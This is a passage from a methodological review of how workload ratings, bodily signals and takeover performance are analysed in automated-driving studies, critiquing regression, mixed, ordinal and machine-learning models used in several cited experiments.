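design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of ratings per driver and *ρ* is the correlation between two ratings from the same driver. With 2.92 ratings per driver and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 1.92 × 0.5 = 1.96. Standard errors for personal traits grow by a factor of √1.96 = 1.4, and their *t*-values shrink by the same factor.

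| Trait | Type of takeover | Published *t* | Adjusted *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar with automated vehicles | Mandatory | 2.33 | 1.66 |
| Has ridden an automated shuttle | Mandatory | 3.67 | 2.62 |
| Master's degree | Mandatory | −2.07 | −1.48 |
| Has ridden an automated shuttle | Discretionary | −3.56 | −2.54 |
| Master's degree | Discretionary | −3.28 | −2.34 |
| Aged 40–60 | Discretionary | −2.38 | −1.70 |
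| Locus of control | Discretionary | 3.85 | 2.75 |
| Under two years' driving | Discretionary | 4.99 | 3.56 |

Three of the eight coefficients are no longer significant, including the one for familiarity in mandatory takeovers. The 16-point difference between familiarity's coefficients in mandatory and discretionary takeovers also becomes less certain, with a 95% confidence interval that now runs from about 0 to 32. The 40-point difference for shuttle riding stays well above zero, with an interval of about 18 to 62.

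The adjustment is rough. Some participants made both kinds of takeover, so the number of mandatory ratings per person is probably below 2.92. With two per person, the adjusted *t*-value for familiarity would be 1.90, which is still not significant. The correlation could also be higher than 0.5. *Estimating intracluster correlation for ordinal data* (2022) shows that a linear model can underestimate this correlation for ordinal data.

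A mixed model estimates the correlation from the data by adding a term for each driver:

rating*ᵢⱼ* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁*ᵢⱼ* + *b*₂*x*₂*ᵢⱼ* + … + *uⱼ* + *eᵢⱼ*

This is the *i*th rating from driver *j*. *uⱼ* is how far that driver's ratings tend to lie above or below those of similar drivers, and *eᵢⱼ* is the remaining error. The model assumes that both follow normal distributions centred on zero, with variances *σᵤ²* and *σₑ²*. The correlation between two ratings from the same driver is then *σᵤ²* / (*σᵤ²* + *σₑ²*). If *σᵤ* and *σₑ* are both 15 points, the correlation is 0.5.

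For conditions that change between a driver's takeovers, such as multitasking, a mixed model can estimate the effect more precisely because it compares each driver's ratings with and without the condition. In a balanced experiment with a correlation of 0.5 between a driver's ratings, the standard error would be about 30% smaller than in an ordinary regression. A mixed model can also let the effect of multitasking vary between drivers, but it needs at least three ratings per driver to estimate that variation well.

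### Predictors chosen after looking at the data

Ansar and Farooq first ran more than 350 comparisons across ten measures, including workload, locus of control and several driving measures. They found 114 significant differences and used the results to choose predictors for their regressions. If no real differences existed, about 18 of 350 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

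More comparisons were significant than the 18 expected by chance, which suggests that many of the differences are real, but the tests also assume that every observation is independent. With a design effect of 1.96, the false-positive rate for a driver trait is about 16% instead of 5%. If that rate applied to all 350 comparisons, chance alone would produce about 57 significant results.

Choosing predictors this way also exaggerates the effects of those that pass. A trait that truly adds 5 points to the workload rating is more likely to pass if it happens to add 10 in this sample, and the regression then estimates its coefficient from the same sample. Adjusted *R*-squared for discretionary takeovers is 0.53, against an unadjusted 0.56, but it corrects only for the 12 parameters in the model, not for the predictors that Ansar and Farooq tried and left out.

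To measure the exaggeration, a researcher can set aside a fifth of the drivers, choose the predictors and fit the model using the rest, and then predict the ratings of the drivers set aside. Repeating this for each fifth gives a fairer estimate of how well the model predicts new drivers' ratings. Choosing the predictors before collecting the data avoids the problem.

### Steps of unequal size

Moving a rating from 85 to 95 may take more extra workload than moving it from 45 to 55. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence from Estes (2015) that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, climbing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A simple curve of this shape is:

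rating = 100 / (1 + *e*^(−*w*))

Here *w* is workload in arbitrary units, and *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718.

| Workload (*w*) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 5 | 12 | 27 | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 |

One extra unit of workload raises a rating of 50 by 23 points, but a rating of 88 by only 7.

A linear regression can show an interaction that doesn't exist in the workload itself. Suppose texting adds one unit of workload to every takeover, and this raises the rating of a moderate takeover from 50 to 73 and that of a hard one from 88 to 95. From a linear regression, we would wrongly conclude that texting matters less when the takeover is hard. *A method for ordinal outcomes* describes a simulation designed to test for this error by fitting a linear model with an interaction to data generated without one.

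In *Power law model for subjective mental workload*, Fürstenau and Radüntz (2021) also use an S-shaped curve to model how air traffic controllers' ratings on a five-level scale rise with the number of aircraft per hour. They treat the five levels as equally spaced, so any unevenness in the scale becomes part of the curve. But the curve doesn't prove that the steps are unequal. The number of radio calls controllers made also levelled off in heavy traffic, so the work itself may have stopped rising as fast as the traffic did.

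A researcher can check whether the scale has created an interaction by converting the scores to ln[score / (100 − score)] and refitting the model. This straightens the curve in the table. If the interaction disappears, the data can't show that it is real. The conversion assumes a particular curve, whereas an ordinal model estimates the size of the steps between adjacent ratings from the data.

### Opposite and curved effects

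A single coefficient can hide opposite effects. For example, shuttle riding has coefficients of opposite sign in Ansar and Farooq's discretionary and mandatory models. Their average, weighted by the approximate number of takeovers in each model, is 2 points, so a pooled model with one coefficient for shuttle riding would suggest almost no effect.

An interaction term lets the effect differ:

rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁(shuttle) + *b*₂(mandatory) + *b*₃(shuttle × mandatory)

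With *b*₁ = −0.153 and *b*₃ = 0.401, the effect of shuttle riding is −0.153 in discretionary takeovers and −0.153 + 0.401 = 0.248 in mandatory ones. The test of *b*₃ shows whether the two effects differ. In a balanced experiment, however, the standard error of *b*₃ is twice that of the average effect, so detecting an interaction as large as that effect takes four times as many takeovers.

Linear regression can also miss curved relationships. Suppose drivers rate a takeover at 55 after doing nothing, 40 after an easy game and 55 after a hard one. If the researcher codes the three conditions as 0, 1 and 2, the fitted line is flat at 50, and difficulty seems to have no effect. Such curves are plausible. Ansar and Farooq cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues that used Tetris to create five levels of workload, in which drivers took over best after a moderate level.

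The curve is visible in the errors, which average +5, −10 and +5 in the three conditions instead of about zero in each. A researcher can fix the model by giving each condition its own dummy variable or, for a continuous predictor such as age, by adding its square.

### An ordinal mixed model in full

An ordinal mixed model estimates the size of the steps and allows for repeated ratings. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, recommend a version called the cumulative link mixed model. It assumes that each takeover produces some amount of workload on a hidden, continuous scale:

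hidden workload*ᵢⱼ* = *b*₁*x*₁*ᵢⱼ* + *b*₂*x*₂*ᵢⱼ* + … + *uⱼ* + *eᵢⱼ*

Cutpoints divide this hidden scale into the ratings on the form. A driver gives a 7, for example, if the hidden workload lies between the cutpoint that separates 6 from 7 and the one that separates 7 from 8. The probability of a rating of *k* or lower is:

P(rating*ᵢⱼ* ≤ *k*) = Φ(*τₖ* − *b*₁*x*₁*ᵢⱼ* − *b*₂*x*₂*ᵢⱼ* − … − *uⱼ*)

Here *τₖ* is the cutpoint between *k* and *k* + 1, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. The error *eᵢⱼ* has a standard deviation of 1, which sets the unit of the hidden scale. The driver term *uⱼ* is normally distributed, as in the linear mixed model. The cutpoints replace the constant, and the software estimates them together with the coefficients. The probability of a rating of exactly *k* is P(rating ≤ *k*) − P(rating ≤ *k* − 1).

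Syiem and Velloso fitted this model to physical demand ratings from 0 to 10 on the NASA-TLX. Thirty people had followed exercise videos on a display that stayed at one height, that they adjusted by hand or that adjusted itself. Adjusting it by hand raised hidden workload by 0.755 compared with the automatic display, and the cutpoint between 6 and 7 was 0.381. The chance that an average person (*u* = 0) gives a rating of 7 or more is therefore:

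- automatic display: 1 − Φ(0.381) = 35%
- display adjusted by hand: 1 − Φ(0.381 − 0.755) = 65%

The driver term, here a person term, had a standard deviation of 1.368. For someone one standard deviation above average on this term, the same change raises the chance from 84% to 96%. Ratings differed more between people than between displays. The correlation between two ratings from the same person was 1.368² / (1.368² + 1) = 0.65, so the 0.5 assumed for Ansar and Farooq's drivers is not extreme.

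The cutpoints also fit an S-shaped curve. They were 0.4 to 0.6 apart in the middle of the scale and 1.0 to 1.2 apart towards the ends, so a one-point change in rating near the ends required about twice as large a change in hidden workload. These distances are imprecise because there were only 90 ratings, and they partly depend on the assumption that the errors are normally distributed.

The standard model assumes that a predictor shifts hidden workload by the same amount at every cutpoint. This assumption would fail if, for example, texting moved many drivers from 8 to 9 but didn't affect those who would answer 2. Researchers can test it with the Brant test and relax it by letting the effect of texting vary between cutpoints. They can also relax the model's assumption that ratings are equally spread out in every condition. In simulations reported in *Rating norms should be calculated from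 cumulative link mixed effects models*, the results were fairly robust when the hidden variable or the differences between rated items were not normally distributed.

Ordinal models work best with a limited number of categories. Syiem and Velloso warn that the fitting software may fail to find a solution for ratings from a 0–100 slider, and that the model can't handle weighted TLX scores. The raw TLX total is also hard to model this way, because six scales with 21 marks each can produce 121 different totals. A sensible approach is to use ordinal models for individual scales and beta regression for the total.

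### Do ordinal models find more?

Few researchers use cumulative link models. In 94 papers from the 2024 CHI conference, Syiem and Velloso counted 594 analyses of ordinal data, only 10 of which used these models. They also point out that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common alternative for paired ratings, still assumes equal steps between ratings because it subtracts one rating from another.

A reanalysis of workload ratings from an experiment by Fitton and colleagues shows what an ordinal model can add. In the experiment, 102 people learned to assemble a puzzle in one of four ways. The original analysis of variance showed no differences between the groups on any of the nine scales. The ordinal models showed differences on two, physical demand (*p* = 0.019) and stress (*p* = 0.037).

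This is weak evidence that ordinal models detect more effects. Nine scales with three comparisons each make 27 tests, of which one or two should be significant by chance. The original analysis also tested whether the four groups differed at all, while the ordinal models compared three of them with the fourth. Liddell and Kruschke, whom Syiem and Velloso cite, provide stronger evidence by showing that treating ordinal data as evenly spaced can produce false positives, miss real effects and even reverse the order of two group averages.

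Ordinal results are also easy to misreport. Some versions of the model give odds ratios, and the ratio for physical demand was 0.30. Syiem and Velloso suggest describing this as "70% less likely" to report higher demand, but that treats odds as probabilities. If half the comparison group rates demand above some level, that group's odds are 1 and the other group's are 0.30. Odds of 0.30 correspond to a probability of 23%, so a high rating is about half as likely as in the comparison group. Reporting predicted probabilities avoids the confusion.

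### A generalised mixed model in a takeover study

Cumulative link mixed models are a type of generalised linear mixed model, which combines a term for each driver with a distribution that suits the outcome. *Will drivers cognitively disengage from previous tasks following scheduled takeovers?* (2026) used generalised linear mixed models to analyse self-reports of attention residue, in which drivers keep thinking about an earlier task after they start driving.

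The researchers interviewed people to identify nine factors that might affect attention residue, then tested six of them in an experiment with low and high driving demand. Three predicted the self-reports: driving demand, motivation in the situation, and a tendency to mind-wander while driving. Choosing candidate factors from interviews is safer than screening hundreds of comparisons in the same data used to estimate the coefficients.

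The three results differ in strength, even with a suitable model. The experimenters varied driving demand, so its effect is easier to interpret as causal. Someone who describes themselves as prone to mind-wandering may also be more inclined to report attention residue, and a driver term can't remove that link. The name "generalised linear mixed model" covers many models, so a report should state which distribution the researchers used.

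### Boosted trees and neural networks

Boosted trees predict a rating by adding up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. One tree might split takeovers by time budget and then split only the short ones by traffic. Boosted trees can therefore capture curves and interactions that the researcher didn't specify. Neural networks can do the same by passing the predictors through layers of adjustable weights.

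Neither method gives a simple coefficient for each predictor, so researchers often calculate SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the predictors. If the average prediction is 45 and one driver's is 60, the SHAP values might be +10 for texting, +8 for heavy traffic and −3 for age.

Flexible models need a lot of data. Ansar and Farooq trained a neural network to predict how soon drivers took over, with 3.55 seconds as the limit for a safe takeover. With ten predictors and two layers of 30 nodes each, the network had about 1,300 weights. Their driving data contain 133 mandatory takeovers, and they used 80% for training, so they had little more than 100 takeovers to fit those weights.

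On test data, the network scored 0.587 on the concordance index, the share of pairs of takeovers that a model puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. A Cox model, a standard regression for the time until an event, scored 0.69 with seven predictors. The comparison is biased towards the Cox model if its score comes from the data used to fit it. But with fewer than 30 test takeovers, the network's score is hard to distinguish from guessing.

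SHAP values describe how a model uses its predictors but can't show whether the model is right about drivers, and this network predicted poorly. Its SHAP values link two to five years of driving experience with slower takeovers, while the Cox model links it with faster ones. The association with heavy traffic also reverses between the two models. Ansar and Farooq suggest that the network may have captured nonlinear relationships that the Cox model missed, but the small sample is at least as likely an explanation.

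Neither method solves the problem of repeated ratings by itself. Liang and colleagues, who used boosted trees, had 466 takeovers from 57 drivers and recorded 14 traits for each driver. If a researcher split such data at random into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine, almost every driver being tested would also have several takeovers in the training data. Fourteen traits are enough to identify most of the drivers, so the trees could learn each driver's usual rating and seem to predict it from age or trust. Keeping all of a driver's takeovers in the same part prevents this.

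Repeating the procedure 100 times, as Liang and colleagues did, doesn't add drivers. They report an adjusted *p*-value of about 10⁻⁵⁴ for self-rated takeover skill as a predictor of how much more time drivers wanted. With one independent value per driver, the correlation across 57 drivers would have to be above 0.99 to produce a *p*-value that small. More likely, the test counted repeated fits to the same data as separate evidence.

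Boosted trees are still useful for finding effects that a simpler model leaves out. If they predict ratings from drivers outside the training data clearly better than a mixed model does, the researcher can look for the nonlinear effect or interaction responsible, add it to the mixed model and test it on further data.

### When a linear model is good enough

Linear regression coefficients are easy to read because they are in questionnaire points. Readers can compare a coefficient of 7 directly with a 5-point effect of the manoeuvre or a 15-point effect of the earlier task. Beta and ordinal regression coefficients need converting before readers can compare them this way.

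Linear and curved models also give similar answers in the middle of the scale. On the S-shaped curve in the table, the slope is 16% lower at a rating of 30 or 70 than at 50, but 64% lower at 90. The average published NASA-TLX score is 42, so many studies have averages in the range where a straight line works well.

Individual ratings can be far from the middle of the scale even when their average is near it. Ansar and Farooq's discretionary ratings had a standard deviation of about 25 points. If those ratings were roughly normal around an average of 50, about four in ten would be below 30 or above 70.

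A linear mixed model is a good default for the raw TLX total, with beta regression as a check. Including a driver term matters more than choosing between linear and beta regression. In Ansar and Farooq's data, accounting for repeated ratings changes the conclusion about familiarity, while accounting for the limits of the scale mainly changes predictions for unusual combinations of traits. An ordinal mixed model is safer for individual scales, where answers more often pile up at one end, as they may for physical demand in an easy takeover.

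### Checklist

1. Before collecting ratings, write down the predictors and any interactions to be tested. Label anything added later as exploratory.
2. Count the drivers in every category. Merge categories with only a handful, and refit the model without each driver in turn.
3. Include a driver term whenever drivers give more than one rating, and report the correlation between ratings from the same driver.
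4. Plot the ratings and count the predictions outside the scale. If either shows a problem, use beta regression for the total and an ordinal model for individual scales.
5. Plot the errors against each predictor to look for curves.
6. Refit any model that has an important interaction on a converted or ordinal scale, and report whether the interaction remains.
7. Test predictions on drivers the model has not seen. Repeat the choice of predictors each time, and keep each driver's takeovers together.
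8. Publish the number of drivers and ratings behind each coefficient, the confidence intervals and, if possible, the anonymised ratings.

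## Comparing the ratings with bodily signals and takeover performance

Workload ratings, bodily signals and driving performance are only loosely related in takeover studies. In a 2025 analysis of 812 takeovers, heart activity, breathing and gaze were weakly related to drivers' workload ratings, and higher ratings were associated with slightly slower takeovers but not with rougher ones. A harder memory task before the takeover reduces drivers' safety margin in some experiments and makes no difference in others. The strongest associations come from questionnaires that drivers fill in after a takeover, when they already know how it went.

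### What each measure registers

Sensors can record bodily signals throughout a takeover, when a driver can't answer questions, but none measures workload directly. The nerves that widen the pupils, speed up the heart and make the skin sweat also respond to fright and physical effort.

The detection-response task is the button-pressing test from Müller and colleagues' and Stapel and colleagues' experiments.

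| Measure | What it registers | What else changes it | How quickly it responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Mental effort and arousal, which widen the pupil | Brightness, focusing on near objects, emotion | About a second |
| Heart rate | Arousal and physical effort | Movement, breathing, fright | Often ten seconds or more |
| Heart rate variability | Differences in the time between beats, which usually shrink under load | Breathing, age, missed beats in the recording | Usually needs about a minute of data |
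| Skin conductance | Sweating, which increases with arousal | Fright, heat, movement | A few seconds |
| Detection-response task | Attention left over from the main task | Busy hands, low motivation | One reading per light or tone |

The detection-response task suits long drives better than takeovers. With a tone every 3 to 5 seconds, as in Stapel and colleagues' road experiment, a ten-second takeover contains only two or three tones. Responding to them also gives drivers more to do when they are already busy taking over control.

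### What agreement and disagreement can mean

Agreement between workload ratings and sweating is better evidence that both reflect workload when the conditions differ in difficulty but not in danger, such as an easy and a hard memory task. If drivers rate their workload higher and sweat more when the time budget is short, both increases may reflect workload, but fear could also have caused them.

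Ratings and bodily signals can disagree for several reasons. The rating may describe the takeover while the signal was recorded in the minutes before it. Something other than workload may affect the signal, which could explain why pupils were larger with the less demanding time budget in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. People may also misjudge their workload, as Stapel and colleagues concluded about drivers who reacted more slowly with Autopilot on.

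Random error alone can make two good measures seem to disagree:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the signal)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is not random error. If reliability is 0.7 for a rating and 0.3 for a short heart recording, the two would correlate at only 0.46 even if they measured the same state. Researchers can estimate reliability by putting the same drivers through the same condition twice.

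### Signals second by second

In *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020), Du, Yang and Zhou recorded 102 university students during eight takeovers each and obtained usable data from 683 takeovers. The students did a visual 1-back or 2-back task on a tablet for about 90 seconds, then had 4 or 7 seconds to deal with an event such as roadworks or a cyclist ahead.

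Heart rate variability was lower during the 2-back task, as expected under a higher load, but the task accounted for only about 1% of its variation, compared with about 16% of the variation in how long drivers looked at the road. After the takeover request, the earlier task made no detectable difference to blinking, skin conductance or heart rate.

With a time budget of 4 seconds, drivers blinked less between the second and fourth seconds after the request, and their skin response was stronger from the fifth second to the ninth. Heart rate changed later, differing between heavy and light oncoming traffic only after 12 seconds and until about 27. Averaging every signal over the first ten seconds would therefore capture the skin response but miss the change in heart rate.

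The traffic result is also weaker than it looks, because traffic changed how often heart rate rose but hardly changed the average rise. Du and colleagues found that heart rate rose by at least 2 beats per minute in 48% of takeovers with heavy traffic and 38% with light traffic. But the rises were smaller in heavy traffic. Across all takeovers, the average rise calculated from the published figures was about 1.7 beats per minute in heavy traffic and 1.9 in light traffic.

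The students rated their performance after each takeover, but not their workload. None of the five signals compared with these performance ratings had a correlation stronger than −0.09. The experiment is useful for choosing when to measure each signal, but it can't show whether the signals match perceived workload.

### A model linking signals, ratings and performance

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers’ Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, collected bodily signals and workload ratings from 42 drivers. Each driver made 21 takeovers, one for every combination of three scenarios and seven task conditions. The scenarios were a motorway exit, an accident that required a lane change, and fog that only required slowing down. Before each takeover request, drivers did one of three *n*-back tasks, one of two counting tasks, a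 spatial puzzle or no task. The request came 10 seconds before the automation switched off.

They analysed the data with a structural equation model. The first part of the model combines related measurements into one variable. Workload, for example, combined the ratings for mental demand, temporal demand, effort and frustration. They left out physical demand and performance because these ratings fitted too poorly. The second part estimates the links between the variables together, so the model allows heart activity to be linked to takeover time directly, through workload, or both ways.

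A workload rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a takeover time about 0.2 standard deviations longer. If takeover times had a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, as in Liang and colleagues' experiment, the difference would be about a quarter of a second. Workload was not significantly associated with takeover quality, which combined braking, acceleration and sideways movement.

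The bodily signals were even more weakly linked to workload ratings. Heart rate variability that was one standard deviation lower was associated with a workload rating 0.1 standard deviations higher. Multiplying this by the 0.2 link between workload ratings and takeover time gives an indirect association of 0.02 standard deviations, or less than three hundredths of a second. Skin conductance was linked to trust in the automation but not to workload, so it would be a poor substitute for a workload rating.

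Wang and colleagues found no direct links between bodily signals and performance, and concluded that the signals relate to performance only through drivers' workload and trust. The data are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish the order of events, and a direct link could have been too weak to detect. One of the model's fit measures (0.931) is also below the minimum acceptable value that Wang and colleagues list (0.95).

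### Low ratings after a memory task

In *When Context Dominates* (July 2026), Azimi and colleagues put 38 drivers through six takeovers, in which the hazard was either a pedestrian or a crashed car. Before each takeover, drivers had no task, held a conversation or did a spoken 2-back task. Azimi and colleagues argue that the bodily signals match the lower workload ratings after the 2-back task, and that watching the automation with nothing else to do may itself be demanding.

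The skin data only weakly support this. In the pedestrian scenario, the model estimates 4.9 skin responses per recording with no task and 2.0 with the 2-back task, but the rate per minute did not differ significantly (3.3 against 2.7). Dividing the counts by the rates suggests that recordings lasted about 90 seconds with no task and 45 seconds with the 2-back task, so most of the difference in counts probably comes from the shorter recordings.

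Heart rate variability showed no overall effect, but the recordings may contain errors. The beat-to-beat measure averaged about 195 milliseconds, whereas healthy adults at rest usually average around 40. A few missed beats could explain this. At 75 beats per minute, missing one beat in a minute would turn a true value of 40 into about 138. The filter would not catch this error, because it removed a recording only if the time between beats changed by more than 2.5 seconds from one interval to the next, and a missed beat at that heart rate changes it by only 0.8 seconds.

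The researchers also estimated brain activity by shining near-infrared light through the forehead to measure blood oxygen. Neither task had a consistent effect. Compared with no task, oxygen was lower after a conversation in the pedestrian scenario and with the 2-back task in the crash scenario, but it was not significantly lower with the 2-back task in the pedestrian scenario.

Wang and colleagues' ratings fit better with the idea that the takeover only seemed easy after the memory task. They reminded drivers to rate the period before the takeover request, and the ratings were lowest with no task and rose with the difficulty of the *n*-back task. If monitoring were more demanding than a 2-back task, the ratings should have been higher with no task. Comparing the two studies gives only indirect evidence, because Azimi and colleagues' drivers rated the scenario as a whole after the takeover,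 and the drivers and roads also differed.

Driving performance followed a different pattern from the ratings. The manoeuvre took about 15.1 seconds with the pedestrian and 8.6 with the crashed car, but drivers rated the workload similarly for both hazards. The tasks changed the ratings but not the length of the manoeuvre. The pedestrian takeover was not necessarily harder, since a driver may have to stop for a person standing in the road, which takes longer than steering around a car. The pedestrian also came earlier in the session, when drivers had less practice.

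### Does a higher workload make the takeover worse?

In Ma and colleagues' 2020 experiment with Tetris, drivers took over best after a moderate workload. This inverted-U pattern is plausible because a driver with too little to do may become drowsy and one with too much may have no capacity left.

Goodridge, Gonçalves and Arabian (2026), in *The impact of N-back-induced mental workload and time budget on takeover performance*, found that a 2-back memory task had no consistent or substantial effect on the timing or quality of takeovers. Their 37 drivers used a hands-off Level 2 system once while doing the task and once while monitoring the road. The car in front then braked, leaving a time budget of 3 or 5 seconds. With the shorter budget, drivers responded faster but steered more erratically afterwards.

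These results don't necessarily conflict. If drivers scored 60 for takeover performance after monitoring, 80 after an easy task and 60 after a hard one, comparing only monitoring with the hard task would show no difference, even though workload affects performance. Goodridge and colleagues tested only two levels, so their result could mean that workload has no effect or that the two levels lie on opposite sides of the peak. Detecting an inverted U requires at least three levels, including one in which drivers have nothing to do.

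Liang and colleagues tested drivers with three levels of *n*-back task. The task affected satisfaction and worry, and it also reduced minimum time to collision, a measure in seconds of how close drivers came to hitting the obstacle. They describe all three outcomes as getting worse with the task, with no peak at the middle level. But even the easiest level, the 0-back, gave drivers something to do, so the experiment did not test the underloaded end of the curve.

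### Is braking automatic?

Goodridge and colleagues suggest that drivers brake automatically when the car in front slows down, so a memory task doesn't interfere with braking. Changing lanes requires deliberate control and may be more vulnerable to interference.

The drivers in Liang and colleagues' experiment had to change lanes around a collision. The *n*-back task reduced their minimum time to collision but had no significant effect on their hardest braking (p = 0.147) or sharpest steering (p = 0.074). This partly supports the suggestion, because load reduced the safety margin in a manoeuvre that requires planning.

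However, these drivers had to look at the *n*-back task. In Du and colleagues' study, students spent less time looking at the road during a visual 2-back task than during a 1-back task. Drivers in Liang and colleagues' experiment may likewise have come closer to the obstacle because they had seen less of the road. This could explain the result even if lane changes do not need more deliberate control.

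The tasks in *When Context Dominates* were spoken, which avoids this problem. They had no significant effect on braking for the pedestrian. With the crashed car, which drivers could steer around, the total speed lost through braking fell from about 18 metres per second with no task to about 12 with either task. Load therefore affected braking more when drivers had a choice of manoeuvre. But less braking is not necessarily worse, and most of the other driving measures showed no such pattern.

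Wang and colleagues already have data for a better test of this suggestion. Drivers, tasks and warning time were the same in both of their scenarios, but the fog scenario required only slowing down, while the accident scenario required a lane change. If the suggestion is right, harder tasks should make takeovers worse in the accident scenario but not in the fog. The researchers adjust for the scenario in their published model but don't report whether the effect of workload differs between scenarios.

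### When the takeover changes the rating

A workload rating collected after a takeover can reflect how well the takeover went. Suppose two drivers experience the same workload, but one passes the obstacle easily and the other almost hits it. The first rates the workload at 50 and the second, still shaken, at 65. Because of this reverse causation, high ratings would go with bad takeovers across many drivers even if workload had no effect on performance.

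Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by asking drivers about the period before the takeover request. But drivers still answered after the takeover, so a near miss could have affected their memory of the minutes before it.

A bad takeover can change the workload rating that follows it, but not the task the driver was doing beforehand. To test whether workload harms performance, researchers should therefore compare performance between randomly assigned tasks, as Goodridge and colleagues did, and use the ratings only to check that the tasks differed in difficulty.

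### Spare capacity

Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Role of Driver Perception in Takeover Time*, measured spare capacity (perceived capability minus perceived demand) with eight statements, three about demand and five about capability. Drivers rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) after every takeover. The answers below are made up.

| Statement about | Empty road | Dense traffic |
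|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2 | 4 |
| Visual demand | 2 | 5 |
| Having little time left | 2 | 3 |
| **Average demand** | **2.0** | **4.0** |
| Anticipating what would happen | 4 | 3 |
| Responding promptly | 4 | 4 |
| Adjusting speed | 5 | 4 |
| Changing lanes | 4 | 2 |
| Keeping a safe distance | 5 | 2 |
| **Average capability** | **4.4** | **3.0** |
| **Spare capacity** | **2.4** | **−1.0** |

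In a later analysis of the same experiment, Liang and colleagues fitted this line to the average takeover time at each level of spare capacity:

average takeover time = 3.01 − 0.33 × spare capacity

The averages were 2.2 seconds for the empty road and 3.3 seconds for dense traffic. Spare capacity correlated strongly with these averages (−0.98), but averaging removes most of the differences between individual takeovers. For single takeovers, spare capacity accounted for only 13% of the variation, and predictions were typically off by 1.2 seconds. Thirteen driver traits alone accounted for 1%, and adding them to spare capacity brought almost no improvement.

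Traits were more useful for predicting spare capacity itself. They accounted for 20% of its variation, traffic and the *n*-back task for 18%, and all of these together for 39%.

Some of the link with takeover time is probably circular. One capability statement is "I responded to the takeover request promptly", and a slow driver has good reason to disagree with it. A slow driver also has less time left, which raises the demand score. If a late response moves each of these two answers by two points, spare capacity falls by 2/5 + 2/3 = 1.07 points, even if the driver felt no extra workload. Repeating the analysis without the two statements would show how much of the association remains.

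In a third analysis of the experiment, Liang and colleagues started with models based only on driver traits and measured how much the prediction error fell when they added spare capacity. For this analysis, they assessed spare capacity with eye-tracking data as well as the questionnaire.

| Outcome | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with own performance | 37.1% |
| Perceived risk of an accident | 25.9% |
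| Hardest acceleration | 13.9% |
| Hardest braking | 13.1% |
| Takeover time | 11.8% |
| Sharpest steering | 10.0% |
| Perceived time sufficiency | Not significant |
| Minimum time to collision | Not significant |

The largest improvements are for satisfaction and perceived risk, which drivers reported in the same questionnaire as their capability. A driver who has just said that they changed lanes fluently will probably also say they were satisfied with their performance. The improvements of 10 to 14% for recorded driving are stronger evidence, but they may be partly circular too, because the eye-tracking data include glances during the takeover, and a driver who takes longer has more time to check the mirrors.

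Spare capacity did not help predict how quickly drivers looked back at the road or pressed the button to enable manual control. Situation awareness, measured by questions and glances, reduced the prediction error for both times by 9 to 10%. The result for spare capacity fits the idea that quick, practised responses depend less on workload than deliberate ones do.

Liang and colleagues conclude that stable driver traits mainly explain perceived time sufficiency and minimum time to collision. Drivers who wanted more time tended to be male, older, less patient and less trusting of the automation. Drivers with a longer minimum time to collision tended to be older, less anxious about takeovers and more trusting.

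But this conclusion is too strong. Although spare capacity added little to the traits in predicting these two outcomes, the models did not include traffic density, so they do not show that the situation was unimportant. Liang and colleagues' analysis of time budgets shows that denser traffic made drivers want more time and reduced their minimum time to collision. If each takeover is treated as a separate observation, traffic accounts for 6 to 7% of the variation in ranked minimum time to collision.

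### Adaptive time budgets

Liang and colleagues propose that cars add a buffer of 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. They based these values on how much more or less time their 57 drivers said they would have liked.

The rule has an awkward jump. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets a budget of 9.35 seconds, but one who needs 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. The same paper contains a smoother alternative, a line fitted to drivers' preferred budgets:

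preferred time budget = 6.14 + 0.86 × takeover time

This gives 8.72 seconds for the first driver and 8.81 for the second.

The adaptive rule's average error in matching drivers' preferred budgets was 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget. This is weak evidence for adapting the budget, because most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds, and a fixed budget of 9 seconds might have matched their preferences just as well. Liang and colleagues also tested the rule on the same drivers whose answers they had used to derive it, apparently with those drivers' measured takeover times. A real car would have to predict those times, and its predictions would be off by a second or more.

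They also report that drivers performed best and felt most comfortable with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds. But every driver had a 7-second budget, so a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds means the driver responded within 1 to 2 seconds. The result shows that drivers who responded quickly did better, but it doesn't show that giving slow drivers more time would help. In a study by Li and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues cite, drivers chose between buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and 4 was the most popular. In another, by Zhang and colleagues, drivers were most satisfied with two-stage warnings when the stages were 7 seconds apart, and paid more attention to their other task when the stages were 9 seconds apart.

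It is also unclear what data the car would use for its prediction. It can't collect a workload rating before an urgent takeover, and in Wang and colleagues' data, bodily signals are too weakly linked to ratings to replace them. Traffic density is a more promising input because it affected both spare capacity and safety margins and the car already monitors it. The car must also detect the problem early enough. At 100 km/h, a time budget of 9.35 seconds requires the car to issue the takeover request 260 metres before the obstacle.

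The drivers in Liang and colleagues' study never experienced an adaptive time budget. A fair test would give the same drivers a fixed 7-second budget, an adaptive budget that averages 9 seconds, and a fixed 9-second budget, in varied order. If drivers do better with the adaptive budget than with the fixed 7 seconds, but no better than with the fixed 9, the benefit comes from the extra time and the car doesn't need to predict their workload.
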